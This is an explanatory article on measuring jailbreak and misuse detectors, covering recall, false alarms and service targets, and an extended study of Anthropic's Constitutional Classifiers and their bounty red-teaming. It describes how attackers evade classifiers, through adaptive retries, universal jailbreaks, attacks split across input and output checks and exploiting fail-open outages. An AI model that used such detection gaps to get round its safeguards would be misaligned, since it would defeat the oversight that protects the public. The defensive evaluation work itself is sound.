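# Testing the systems that detect jailbreaks and policy violations: missed attacks, false alarms and service-level targets

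## How a detection pipeline works and what its targets mean

Companies that offer large language models train them to refuse dangerous requests, such as a request for help with a biological weapon. Some users find ways of prompting the model, called jailbreaks, that get it to do what its safeguards should prevent. Others ask for things that the provider's rules forbid but the model will write without refusing, such as spam. Both kinds of use are policy violations.

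A detection pipeline is the layer of software and people that developers put around a model to catch harmful exchanges. Classifiers, which are themselves models, score the text going in and coming out for harm and flag any that passes a threshold. Monitors look for patterns over longer periods, and human reviewers examine some of what the software flags. The pipeline can fail by letting a harmful exchange through or by stopping or reporting a harmless one. Testing it mostly means measuring how often each failure happens and checking whether the operator stated beforehand what rate it would accept.

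### One exchange, from prompt to account

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the detection pipeline in Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. A set of classification models checks the user's prompt for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grades it as safe, low, medium or high. Optional models check for jailbreak attempts. If the prompt reaches a level that the filter is set to block, the service returns an error instead of an answer.

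A prompt that passes goes to the model. If the product waits for the full response before showing it, the filter can check the whole text and withhold it. If the product shows the response as the model writes it, which engineers call streaming, Microsoft's service releases the text in segments and stops when the filter flags something, by which time the user has read the earlier segments. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, describes the two settings that govern checks during generation: how much new text accumulates before the classifier runs, and how much of the preceding text each check includes again. Checking shorter stretches of new text reduces the user's wait but gives the classifier less context, so a violation that runs over several sentences may never appear whole in any single check.

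A detection pipeline can respond to a flag without refusing the request. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, made from versions of its model Claude, that run alongside the main conversation. When one detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, the pipeline can steer the response by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation. Anthropic stops the model from responding altogether only in a narrow set of cases. A pipeline can also use a fallback, sending the flagged request to a less capable model so that the user still gets an answer. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, an older edition of the same documentation, lists an "annotate only" setting for approved customers, which labels harmful content and lets it through.

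Blocking stops a response during the exchange, while an alert flags the exchange for someone to review later and leaves the response alone. Alerts matter most where a single exchange looks innocent. For possible cyber misuse, and for the tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for each account, which can reveal an automated influence operation that no single message would. Human review follows this analysis. An older statement, Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, describes rules and thresholds that trigger automated actions, and a prioritised queue of human reviews in which staff decide edge cases and audit the automated systems. Finally, the company may warn the user or, in severe cases, close the account.

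The pipeline's length matters for testing because a trial that sends harmful prompts and counts refusals tests the classifiers but not the reviewers. If an alert fires correctly but goes unread for a month, it still counts as a catch in the classifier's statistics, even though nobody has stopped the user.

### The four outcomes and the rates built on them

Every exchange is either harmful or harmless, and the pipeline either flags it or does not.

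| | The pipeline flags it | The pipeline does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchange | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN), a missed attack |
| Harmless exchange | False positive (FP), a false alarm | True negative (TN) |

From counts of these come the four rates that nearly all published results use:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- False negative rate = FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − recall
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
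- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Readers often misread these metrics because their denominators differ. Recall (many papers write "true positive rate") is the share of harmful exchanges that the detector flags, and the false negative rate is the share it misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, so it is the only one of these metrics that measures how likely an alert is to be real when a reviewer opens it. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, 98% of alarms can still be false, as the arithmetic below shows, though it is easy to misread that rate as the share of alarms that are false.

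All of these numbers describe a classifier at a particular threshold, called its operating point. Lowering the threshold makes the classifier catch more attacks but also flag more innocent text. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of 100%, and one that flags nothing scores zero on both. UT Austin's *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides on computer security, notes that it is easy to build a system that detects all attacks or one that never accuses legitimate behaviour, but hard to build one that does both.

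Researchers often summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds with one figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one. The AUROC is useful for comparing two detectors in general, but it can mislead an operator, who runs a detector at only one threshold. If the operator will accept a false positive rate of at most 0.05%, almost all of the curve describes settings the operator would never use, and two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different recall at the setting the operator does use.

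### Rare attacks and the base-rate fallacy

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its detection pipeline has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.05%, which matches the refusal rate Anthropic reports for a recent version of its classifiers. The pipeline catches 0.90 × 100 = 90 harmful exchanges and misses 10. It also flags 0.0005 × 9,999,900 harmless exchanges, or about 5,000. Precision is therefore 90 / (90 + 5,000), or about 1.8%, which means roughly one alarm in 57 is correct.

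The detector in this example is good, but the trouble comes from the base rate, the share of harmful exchanges in all traffic, which here is 1 in 100,000. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) analyzes this problem for software that detects computer break-ins. It begins with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick people who correctly do. The base-rate fallacy is judging a positive result by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson repeats the example in the journal version (Axelsson, 2000) and admits that the answer surprised him too.

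Axelsson assumed a small computer installation that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. The chance that any given record belongs to an intrusion is therefore 2 in 100,000. With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of alarms are real. If recall falls to 70%, the share is still 58%. But if the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect recall. He concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a system far more than the detection rate does. He acknowledged that the installation and its numbers were assumptions, but the result does not depend on their exact values as long as attacks are rare.

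The same holds for the service with 10 million exchanges. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would raise precision from 1.8% to 2.0%, while cutting the false positive rate by a factor of ten, to 0.005%, would raise precision to about 15%. For half the alarms to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to roughly 0.0009%.

One way to get closer is a cascade, in which a detector that uses little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to a second detector that uses more. Suppose the second detector receives the 5,090 flagged exchanges, flags 90% of the harmful ones and clears 98% of the harmless ones. The cascade then catches 81 harmful exchanges and raises 100 false alarms, a precision of 45%, but misses nine more harmful exchanges than the first detector alone. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the second detector does as well on this traffic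 as on any other, even though the only harmless texts it sees are those the first detector flagged.

The harm from low precision depends on what a flag does. If it blocks the exchange, one harmless exchange in 2,000 is wrongly refused, which a company may accept in return for 90 correct blocks. If it alerts a person, one day's traffic produces 5,090 alerts. If each takes five minutes to read, that is about 424 hours of work, or 53 reviewers working eight-hour days. Axelsson believed that a security officer in this position would soon learn to ignore every alarm, even when there was time to investigate them all. He had no measurement to support this, and he left the question of what share of false alarms a person will tolerate to later research. The UT Austin slides also warn that frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore a system or switch it off.

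### Service-level objectives and error budgets

A rate becomes a target when somebody commits to meeting it. The chapter *Service Level Objectives* in Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, a book about running large online services, defines three related terms. A service-level indicator is a carefully defined measurement of some aspect of the service, such as the time it takes to answer a request. A service-level objective is a target value or range for that indicator. A service-level agreement adds a contract with users and consequences for missing the objective. To tell the last two apart, the chapter suggests asking what happens when the provider misses the target. If there is no explicit consequence, it is an objective.

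Google also recommends that an objective state how the provider measures it and under what conditions it holds. An outsider could check the claim that "99% of calls, averaged over one minute and measured across all servers, finish in under 100 milliseconds", whereas "Search is fast" is too vague to check. Statements about AI safeguards often leave out these details. A company may announce that it blocks 99% of attacks without saying which attacks, at what threshold, or with which version of the classifier.

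Five indicators cover most of what an operator would want to promise about a detection pipeline. The objectives in the table are examples, not any company's actual targets.

| Indicator | An objective might read | What makes it hard to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on a fixed test set | The pipeline blocks at least 99% of 1,000 listed attacks, at every release | The set ages, and developers can tune the classifier to it |
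| False positive rate | The pipeline flags at most 0.05% of harmless exchanges in any week | Someone has to read flagged exchanges to know which were harmless |
| Added delay at the 95th percentile | For 95% of responses the checks add less than 200 milliseconds | Delay grows under heavy traffic, when few people run tests |
| Share of traffic screened | At least 99.99% of exchanges get a verdict | Traffic that never reaches the filter is absent from the filter's records |
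| Time from alert to action | Reviewers decide 95% of the gravest alerts within four hours | The clock starts only if an alert exists |

The third row uses a percentile because averages hide slow cases. In Google's example, a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds but 5% of requests take 20 times as long, and an alarm based only on the average would miss changes in those slow requests. Classifiers also have slow cases, and their delay counts toward the same time limit as the model's. According to tianpan.co, if a product promises the first words within two seconds and the output check can take 400 milliseconds, the model has 1.6 seconds. Running checks in parallel reduces their total delay from the sum of their times to the time of the slowest one.

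Coverage, the fourth row, is easy to overlook. Microsoft notes that its filters do not apply to the prompts and completions of audio models such as Whisper. A recall of 99% on screened traffic does not account for attacks in unscreened traffic.

A recall objective also has to specify whether it applies to exchanges or accounts, because the two rates can differ. If catches were independent, a pipeline that catches half of all harmful exchanges would catch at least one from 97% of accounts that send five. Catches are seldom independent, since a user who has found wording that evades the classifier will use it all five times.

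Nobody meets an objective all the time, and Google's engineers do not try to. *Embracing Risk*, another chapter of Google's book, explains the error budget, which is the amount of failure an objective permits. If a service's objective is to answer 99.999% of queries correctly in a quarter, it may fail on 0.001% of them, and a fault that affects 0.0002% uses up a fifth of the budget. While budget remains, developers may release new versions. When it runs out, releases stop and the engineers work on reliability instead. A monitoring system counts the failures, so neither the people who want to release nor the people who want stability can dispute the total.

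The idea applies almost unchanged to false positives. If the target allows 0.05% of 10 million daily exchanges to be wrongly flagged, the monthly budget is about 150,000 exchanges. A faulty update that wrongly flags 0.5% of traffic for one day uses 50,000, a third of that budget. An operator could sensibly halt further changes to the classifier until it understood the cause.

Error budgets suit missed attacks poorly. Monitoring can count failed queries because each leaves an error in a log, but the pipeline marks a missed attack as fine, so there is no running total to compare with a budget. Budgets also treat all errors as equal. Google concedes that failed requests are not all equal, but regards a simple count as a reasonable approximation in many cases. The approximation is poor for misuse, because one missed request for help with a pathogen may outweigh any number of missed insults. This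 partly explains why the targets that AI developers publish are mostly response times, block rates on known attacks, and budgets for refusals or false positives, all of which an operator can measure.

Google also advises against choosing a target based on current performance. A developer that measures a false positive rate of 0.4% and then announces a ceiling of 0.5% will meet its objective, but outsiders will learn very little about whether 0.5% was the right ceiling.

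### When the detector itself fails

When a classifier crashes, runs out of capacity or times out, the pipeline either lets traffic through unscreened (failing open) or stops it (failing closed). According to a post on tianpan.co, most teams have never chosen between the two, and the outcome depends on how a programmer happened to write the error handling. The post cites no survey to support "most", but product documentation does show that defaults differ.

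Microsoft's filter fails open, meaning that if it is down or cannot finish in time, the user's request goes through unfiltered. The response carries the usual success code and includes a message that the filter did not run. Microsoft advises customers to check for that message; those who don't will see no sign of a problem. Mend's *Error handling*, the manual for a commercial set of guardrails, describes the same default and a strict setting that raises an error so the customer's application can stop the request. The documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a classifier that judges text against a policy written by the operator and fails closed, meaning that the request is blocked if the check fails.

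For the service with 10 million exchanges a day, ten minutes of failing open leaves about 69,000 exchanges unscreened. An objective of 99.99% coverage allows the service to miss 1,000 a day, so the outage uses up more than two months of that allowance. On average, fewer than one of the 69,000 exchanges would be harmful, but an attacker who notices the gap and acts quickly could raise that number. Ten minutes of failing closed turns away the same 69,000 exchanges, nearly all of them harmless, which is about as many as two weeks of ordinary false positives. Failing closed also makes the product depend on the detector. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, users get an answer 99.8% of the time.

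Failing closed also allows sabotage, because anyone who can trigger refusals can deny the service to others. tianpan.co cites research in which attackers made Llama Guard 3, a Meta safety classifier, wrongly flag more than 97% of the user requests they had tampered with.

The right default depends on what the detector guards against. Google compares two faults in an application that stores contacts. If profile pictures do not load, engineers should fix the problem while keeping the service running. If one user's private contacts appear on another user's screen, taking the whole service down is appropriate. By the same reasoning, a filter against swearing can fail open, but a filter against help with weapons of mass destruction probably should not. tianpan.co recommends choosing the default separately for each part of a product, falling back on a lighter check where one exists, and sending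 an alert for every bypass. A thorough test would include deliberately switching the detector off to see what the pipeline does.

### Four kinds of test

The easiest test is to replay known attacks. The operator keeps a file of prompts that have caused trouble before, runs each new version of the classifier on it and counts how many prompts are blocked. Because the file stays the same, a drop in the count suggests that the new version broke something. The share blocked is the classifier's recall on that file, and it can stay at 100% for years while attackers move on to other methods.

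Human red teaming looks for the other methods. A red team attacks a system with permission to find its failures, and its members can change course after every refusal, as real attackers do. This takes a lot of skilled time, which affects which version of a system gets tested this way. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype held up against thousands of hours of human red teaming but refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic reported similar robustness for an updated version with far fewer refusals, but based this on synthetic evaluations, which use machine-made test prompts. Both kinds of test are legitimate, but the human red-teaming result applies only to the prototype.

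Testing with attacks doesn't measure false alarms, so operators also need to test with harmless traffic. They can collect difficult harmless cases, such as medical questions, computer security lessons and dark fiction, and replay them whenever the classifier changes. They can also use a shadow deployment, in which the new detector runs on live traffic without blocking anything and people review the exchanges that the old and new detectors classify differently. Live traffic better predicts what users will experience. According to tianpan.co, false positive rates for widely used moderation systems range from well under 1% to over 25% depending on the public benchmark, and no benchmark has the same mix of requests as a particular product. Operators also need to have someone read a sample of what the pipeline blocks, because users who are wrongly refused rarely complain and instead rephrase or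 go elsewhere.

The remaining kind of test covers the part of the pipeline after the classifier. Without warning the reviewers, a tester uses a test account to plant an exchange that should trigger an alert, then records when the alert arrives, how long it waits for review, what the reviewer decides and whether anything happens to the account. Seeded cases like this are the natural way to measure the time from alert to action, and they can expose faults that classifier scores don't reflect, such as alerts that go to a mailbox nobody reads. Public results from such tests are hard to find.

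### How many trials a target needs

A pipeline that blocks every attack in a test may still have a true miss rate above zero, because the test may have been too small to produce a miss. If the pipeline misses each attack with probability p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit this formula to Hanley and give it for samples larger than 30. They recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens.

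To show a miss rate under 1%, a tester needs about 300 attacks, all of them blocked. To show a false positive rate under 0.05%, the tester needs about 6,000 harmless exchanges, all of them allowed through. A single error raises the upper bound on the error rate to roughly 4.7/n, where n is the number of test cases, so the tester would then need about 475 attacks or 9,500 harmless exchanges. These minimums are likely to be enough only if the pipeline does much better than its target. A pipeline with a true false positive rate of 0.04% meets the target but would get through 6,000 harmless exchanges without a false alarm only about 9% of the time.

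Harmless exchanges are plentiful, and a busy service handles 6,000 of them a minute. Where attacks are as rare as 1 in 100,000 exchanges, an operator can estimate the false positive rate without labelling anything, because it almost equals the share of all traffic that the pipeline flags (0.0509% in the example above). At that rate, reviewers would have to read about 30 million randomly sampled exchanges to collect 300 harmful ones, so testers write or gather attacks instead and measure recall on that collection.

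Prompts that share a technique may not be independent. If a technique that fails on one question tends to fail on the rest, three hundred prompts made by applying ten techniques to thirty questions are closer to ten trials than to three hundred. Ten trials without a miss are consistent with a miss rate of about 26%.

Even when trials are independent, the bound applies only to attacks drawn at random from the same source as the test. An adaptive attacker instead changes his prompt after each refusal and tries again, for as long as the provider leaves his accounts open. Suppose the miss rate is 1% and his attempts are independent. After 300 attempts, his chance of at least one success is 95%, by the same calculation that gives the tester's bound. He then repeats what worked, and the miss rate for his attacks rises to near 100%. If he has found a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across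 most harmful requests in a domain, it will also work for most of his other harmful requests in that domain and for anyone he shares it with. No number of clean replays can bound this risk, because the prompt that gets through was not in the population the tester sampled. Red teams therefore often report how many hours skilled people spent and whether they found a working technique in that time, instead of a miss rate.

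## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic presented its first Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025, after a prototype had withstood an estimated 3,000 hours or more of human red teaming. The classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A second generation, which costs much less to run, followed in January 2026. Anthropic has published enough about both generations for outsiders to check some of its arithmetic and conclusions.

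### Classifiers trained on written rules

The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain English that sorts content into permitted and restricted categories. For example, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts instructions for purifying controlled chemicals. Anthropic gave the rules to a version of its model that was trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse requests, and had it write requests and answers in every category. Software then created more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trained two classifiers on all these examples. One read the user's prompt, and the other scored the response after every token (a word or part of a word) and stopped it once the score passed a threshold. If a new danger appears, staff can change the rules and generate new training data without collecting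 examples by hand.

To test a prototype, the company recruited attackers through HackerOne, which runs bug bounties that pay outsiders to report flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants and counted 183 as active. They received ten CBRN questions and could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many the model answered. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. None of their 113 reports drew answers to all ten questions, and nine drew answers to more than six. Anthropic concluded that the best reports had mostly exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading. One had looked like a complete success, but staff traced it to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the response.

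The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, which was too much for a usable product. Anthropic then trained a replacement on a smaller model, expanded the rules on harmless content and chose new thresholds to catch as many test attacks as possible within several limits on false positives. One limit allowed a rise of at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The replacement raised refusals on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

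The 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 conversations, and Anthropic acknowledged that it was not statistically significant. The classifiers that replaced the prototype covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the same method to the broader CBRN rules that the red team had faced, the false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. Human red teamers had targeted only the prototype. Of the machine-generated attacks on the chemical-weapons version, 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% against the same model without classifiers.

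### The public challenge and what an hour measures

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. About 13,960 people tried, in more than 800,000 chats. The figures Anthropic usually quotes, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours, cover only the 339 participants who passed the first question. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their techniques to be universal, another borderline, and the other two not universal. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

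Four successes are 1.2% of 339 people or 0.03% of 13,960, but neither percentage is much use for judging how the system would hold up against a determined attacker. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with a mean of 50. The 339 participants averaged about 11 hours, so most stopped well before the time even the fastest success took. Adding up their hours makes the test look more severe than it was, because a hundred people who each try for ten hours will probably miss a technique that takes a skilled person forty hours to find.

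The hours are also estimates. For the 2025 prototype, Anthropic divided its usage logs into slots of fixed length, counted the slots in which a participant had sent something, and calibrated the total against participants' self-reported hours from surveys. This gave an estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's summary uses the low end of that range, "more than 3,000", and the researchers warned that self-reports may have inflated even this figure. The 4,720 hours average about 26 for each of the 183 active participants.

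Conditions in the challenge differed from real misuse, mostly in the attackers' favour. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer contained enough harmful detail, which a real attacker could learn only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them. The grader made some mistakes, but correcting them would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of submissions.

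### A standard without a number

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for increasingly capable models, requires stronger safeguards once a model might significantly help people with basic scientific training make CBRN weapons. The classifiers had to help meet the deployment standard for this tier, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which requires measures that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic set no numerical target, arguing that nobody can yet base estimates of the risk on real-world statistics. It interpreted the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in the way.

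This reading depends on Anthropic's assumption that a non-expert building such a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The company therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which could supply them all. When the first results came out, the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that the bounty asked for a single technique that worked on every question, since one that worked on a few would still show worrying gaps. A partial jailbreak may be enough for an attacker who lacks only one or two crucial steps, and Anthropic concedes that its protection is weaker when an attacker needs only a little guidance.

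The closest thing to a service-level objective in the ASL-3 report is Anthropic's forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year. This is a very loose target compared with the 99.99% coverage objective used as an example earlier, although an attacker who needs months of help would repeatedly lose access. Anthropic also counts periods when its output classifiers are down and the model answers harmful requests, and will treat them as somewhat worse than periods when a jailbreak is in circulation. It supported the forecast with evidence about how hard jailbreaks are to find and how fast it can fix them, but published no record of the days when one was available.

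Whether the forecast comes true depends on how often a new jailbreak becomes public and how long it keeps working. If one appeared every 30 days and each lasted three to six days, a public jailbreak would work on 10% to 20% of days. Bug bounties are meant to make public jailbreaks less frequent, and rapid response is meant to shorten the time they work.

Bounties give people who find a jailbreak a reason to report it privately. Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000, and calculated that the top payment comes to $520 an hour if a jailbreak takes a skilled person 50 hours. It also hired firms to watch for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets, partly to learn whether anyone was paying more. One invitation-only bounty ended on 18 May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), another opened on 22 May to test the classifiers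 on Claude Opus 4, then a new model.

Rapid response shortens the time a jailbreak keeps working. Anthropic planned to fix most weaknesses within one to ten days by adjusting the classifiers, and to allow weeks or months for attacks that needed a new kind of defence. It tested the quick fix on about 16,000 red-team prompts, split by date. A language model wrote variations on the attacks in the earlier half, and the researchers trained a classifier on those. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although putting it into service could take days. The later attacks came from the same red-teaming programme as the earlier ones, so the experiment shows how well the method handles attacks similar to known ones. The fix also raised false positives on a set of difficult biology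 questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, so a company that makes frequent fixes has to check false positives against its limit each time.

The report also gives block rates for the classifiers that Anthropic was about to release, which stopped 99.7% of 10,000 prompts made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions. Because so few questions were used, the prompts amount to far fewer than 10,000 independent trials. The classifiers also stopped 98.3% of attacks that had drawn detailed answers in earlier bounty testing, compared with 93.1% for the older system that had withstood thousands of hours of red teaming. A system can evidently miss 7% of a collection of strong attacks and still keep a red team from finding one technique that works on everything.

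Even a successful jailbreak may leave the attacker with a less capable model. Anthropic asked 24 people with science backgrounds but no experience in biology to plan how to acquire a virus, and divided them into three groups of eight. Those with an unguarded model did significantly better than those with only the internet. Those with a guarded model and a working jailbreak did about as well as the internet group. With such small groups, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbroken model, and the company cautioned against assuming that other jailbreaks reduce the model's abilities as much.

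### How the 2026 system works

The first generation used separate classifiers for the prompt and the response, and further testing found attacks in which each could look harmless on its own. Anthropic measured how much two of these attacks degraded the model's answers. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggested that somebody could find an attack that did less damage to the answers.

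Anthropic addressed this with a classifier that reads the whole exchange. It first checks the prompt alone, then checks each new batch of tokens together with everything before it as the model writes. Seeing the user's request makes it easier for the classifier to recognise an answer that appears to be about one substance but is really about another. But this classifier was larger than the old output classifier and had to read every response, and the system cost about 50% more to run than the one it replaced. Anthropic offset this with a cascade, in which a smaller language model did the initial screening. In the final system, a probe did that screening instead.

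While a language model produces a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the products to get a score for harm. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. For a mid-sized open model, Anthropic estimated about 377,000 extra arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

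A single odd token can wrongly raise the probe's score, so the researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens during training, and the deployed system keeps a running average. The training label "harmful" applies to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin with several innocent paragraphs, and a probe that learned to flag those would also flag innocent conversations that begin the same way. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. This weighting let the probe give low scores to an innocent opening and heavily penalised confident false alarms.

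The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, and an exchange passes through it as follows.

1. The probe scores the exchange continuously while the model writes.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, nothing else happens and the user sees the response as usual.
3. If it passes the threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. This happened to about 5.5% of traffic.
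4. The system combines the two scores and refuses if the result is too high.

The combined score is

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

where each z is a logit, a score that is positive when a detector considers harm more likely than not and negative when it considers harm less likely. Suppose the probe gives +2 and the classifier −1. The result is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65, which still leans towards harm. If the classifier is surer that the exchange is innocent and gives −4, the result is −0.70. Whether either exchange is refused depends on the final threshold, which the company has not published.

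Averaging the probe's score into the final decision helps because the two detectors tend to make different mistakes, which lets averaging correct more of them. Anthropic found that, on red-team exchanges, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the Haiku classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. However, averaging cannot catch an attack that the probe scores below the first threshold, because that attack never reaches the second classifier. The recall of the whole system therefore cannot exceed the share of attacks that the probe escalates.

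### What the cascade costs

In a cascade, the first detector checks every exchange and sends a share e, the escalation rate, to a second classifier. If the first detector uses a units of compute per exchange and the second uses 1, the cascade uses an average of a + e units per exchange.

| Arrangement | First stage (a) | Escalated (e) | Cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 classifier reads everything | none | all traffic | 1.000 |
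| Small language model, then Haiku 4.5 | about 0.333 | about 0.10 | 0.433 |
| Probe, then Haiku 4.5 | close to 0 | about 0.055 | 0.055 |

The cascade with two language models should therefore use 0.433 / 0.055, or about 7.9, times as much compute as the probe cascade. This matches the roughly eightfold reduction Anthropic reports. A Haiku 4.5 classifier that reads everything would use about 18 times as much compute as the probe cascade. The headline figure of 40 instead compares the probe cascade with the original exchange classifier, which ran on an older model. More efficient software and classifiers that need less compute account for the rest of the difference.

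The table also shows why the probe matters more than the lower escalation rate. In the cascade with two language models, the first stage accounted for about 77% of the total cost because it had to read every exchange, so halving the escalation rate would have saved only 12%. With the probe, nearly all the cost comes from escalated exchanges and therefore depends on e. If a change in users' habits doubled escalations to 11%, the cost of the safeguards would double too, so an operator would want to monitor the escalation rate.

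*Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, puts the compute added by the classifiers at about 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0. The same classifiers add a larger percentage when they guard a model that takes less compute to run.

### How Anthropic tested the new system

Anthropic again ran the tests through HackerOne. Participants received access to the guarded model and eight CBRN questions, and had to develop one strategy that worked on all of them. The largest reward was $35,000. Anthropic paid more for strategies that worked on more questions and added a 5% bonus for each especially detailed answer. It also gave participants practice questions with their marking schemes, and reported that this improved the submissions.

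To grade attacks, language models collected the details in the answers that a model without safeguards gave to each question and turned them into a rubric, a checklist with points. An answer from the guarded model counted as harmful if it earned at least half as many points as the unguarded model's. Anthropic called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it produced harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions, and universal if it did so for all eight. A technique that extracted complete answers to only five questions would therefore not appear in the headline count, which is the kind of omission Willison had complained about.

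Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. The table compares this with the three earlier systems. It gives rates per 100,000 queries, converted from Anthropic's rates per thousand. The intervals are exact 95% Poisson intervals, which give the range of true rates compatible with so few finds, assuming the finds are independent.

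| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 100,000 | 95% interval | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 1.0 to 3.2 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.885 | 0.11 to 3.2 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 5 | 569,000 | 0.878 | 0.29 to 2.1 | 0.036% |
| Probe and Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.505 | 0.01 to 2.8 | 0.050% |

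### What the 0.05% refusal rate measures

The figure of 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. The system flagged one query in 2,000 and blocked none. The probe had escalated 5.5% of traffic, so the system ultimately cleared more than 99% of the escalated queries.

Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries. The paper calls it the proportion of queries refused, which is more accurate, because live traffic arrives without labels and some of the flagged queries may have been real attacks. If a share b of all queries is harmful, then

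flag rate = b × recall + (1 − b) × false positive rate

When attacks are as rare as in the earlier example, the flag rate and the false positive rate are nearly equal. But if one query in 5,000 is harmful and recall is 90%, a flag rate of 0.05% implies a false positive rate of only 0.032%. The flag rate is higher than the false positive rate for any detector that is more likely to flag a harmful query than a harmless one, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the false positive rate in that month's traffic. The flag rate can't be used to estimate missed attacks, because a detector that missed every attack could have the same flag rate.

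The summary also compares two different measures when it presents 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals over an unguarded model, in a sample of 5,000 conversations, for a system that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% is a share of queries, and at that rate up to about 1% of conversations with 20 queries could contain a flag. The table allows a better comparison because it gives Anthropic's production refusal rates for all four systems. Refusals fell by about a third from the first system to the final one, from 0.073% to 0.050% of queries. The two systems in between refused fewer queries than the final one, but Anthropic accepted slightly more refusals in exchange for a much lower cost.

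An average refusal rate over all traffic can also hide differences between groups of users. Anthropic found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers it was compared with, and the first generation had refused a disproportionate number of chemistry questions. If biologists and chemists sent 1% of all queries and received half of the flags, their refusal rate would be 2.5%, fifty times the average. Anthropic has not published a breakdown by profession or subject for live traffic.

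It did not announce a target for live refusals before the shadow deployment either. For the earlier systems, the researchers set a budget of flagging 0.1% of WildChat, and they met it by adjusting the thresholds until the classifiers flagged that share. The live rates were a separate result and were lower.

### Whether robustness improved

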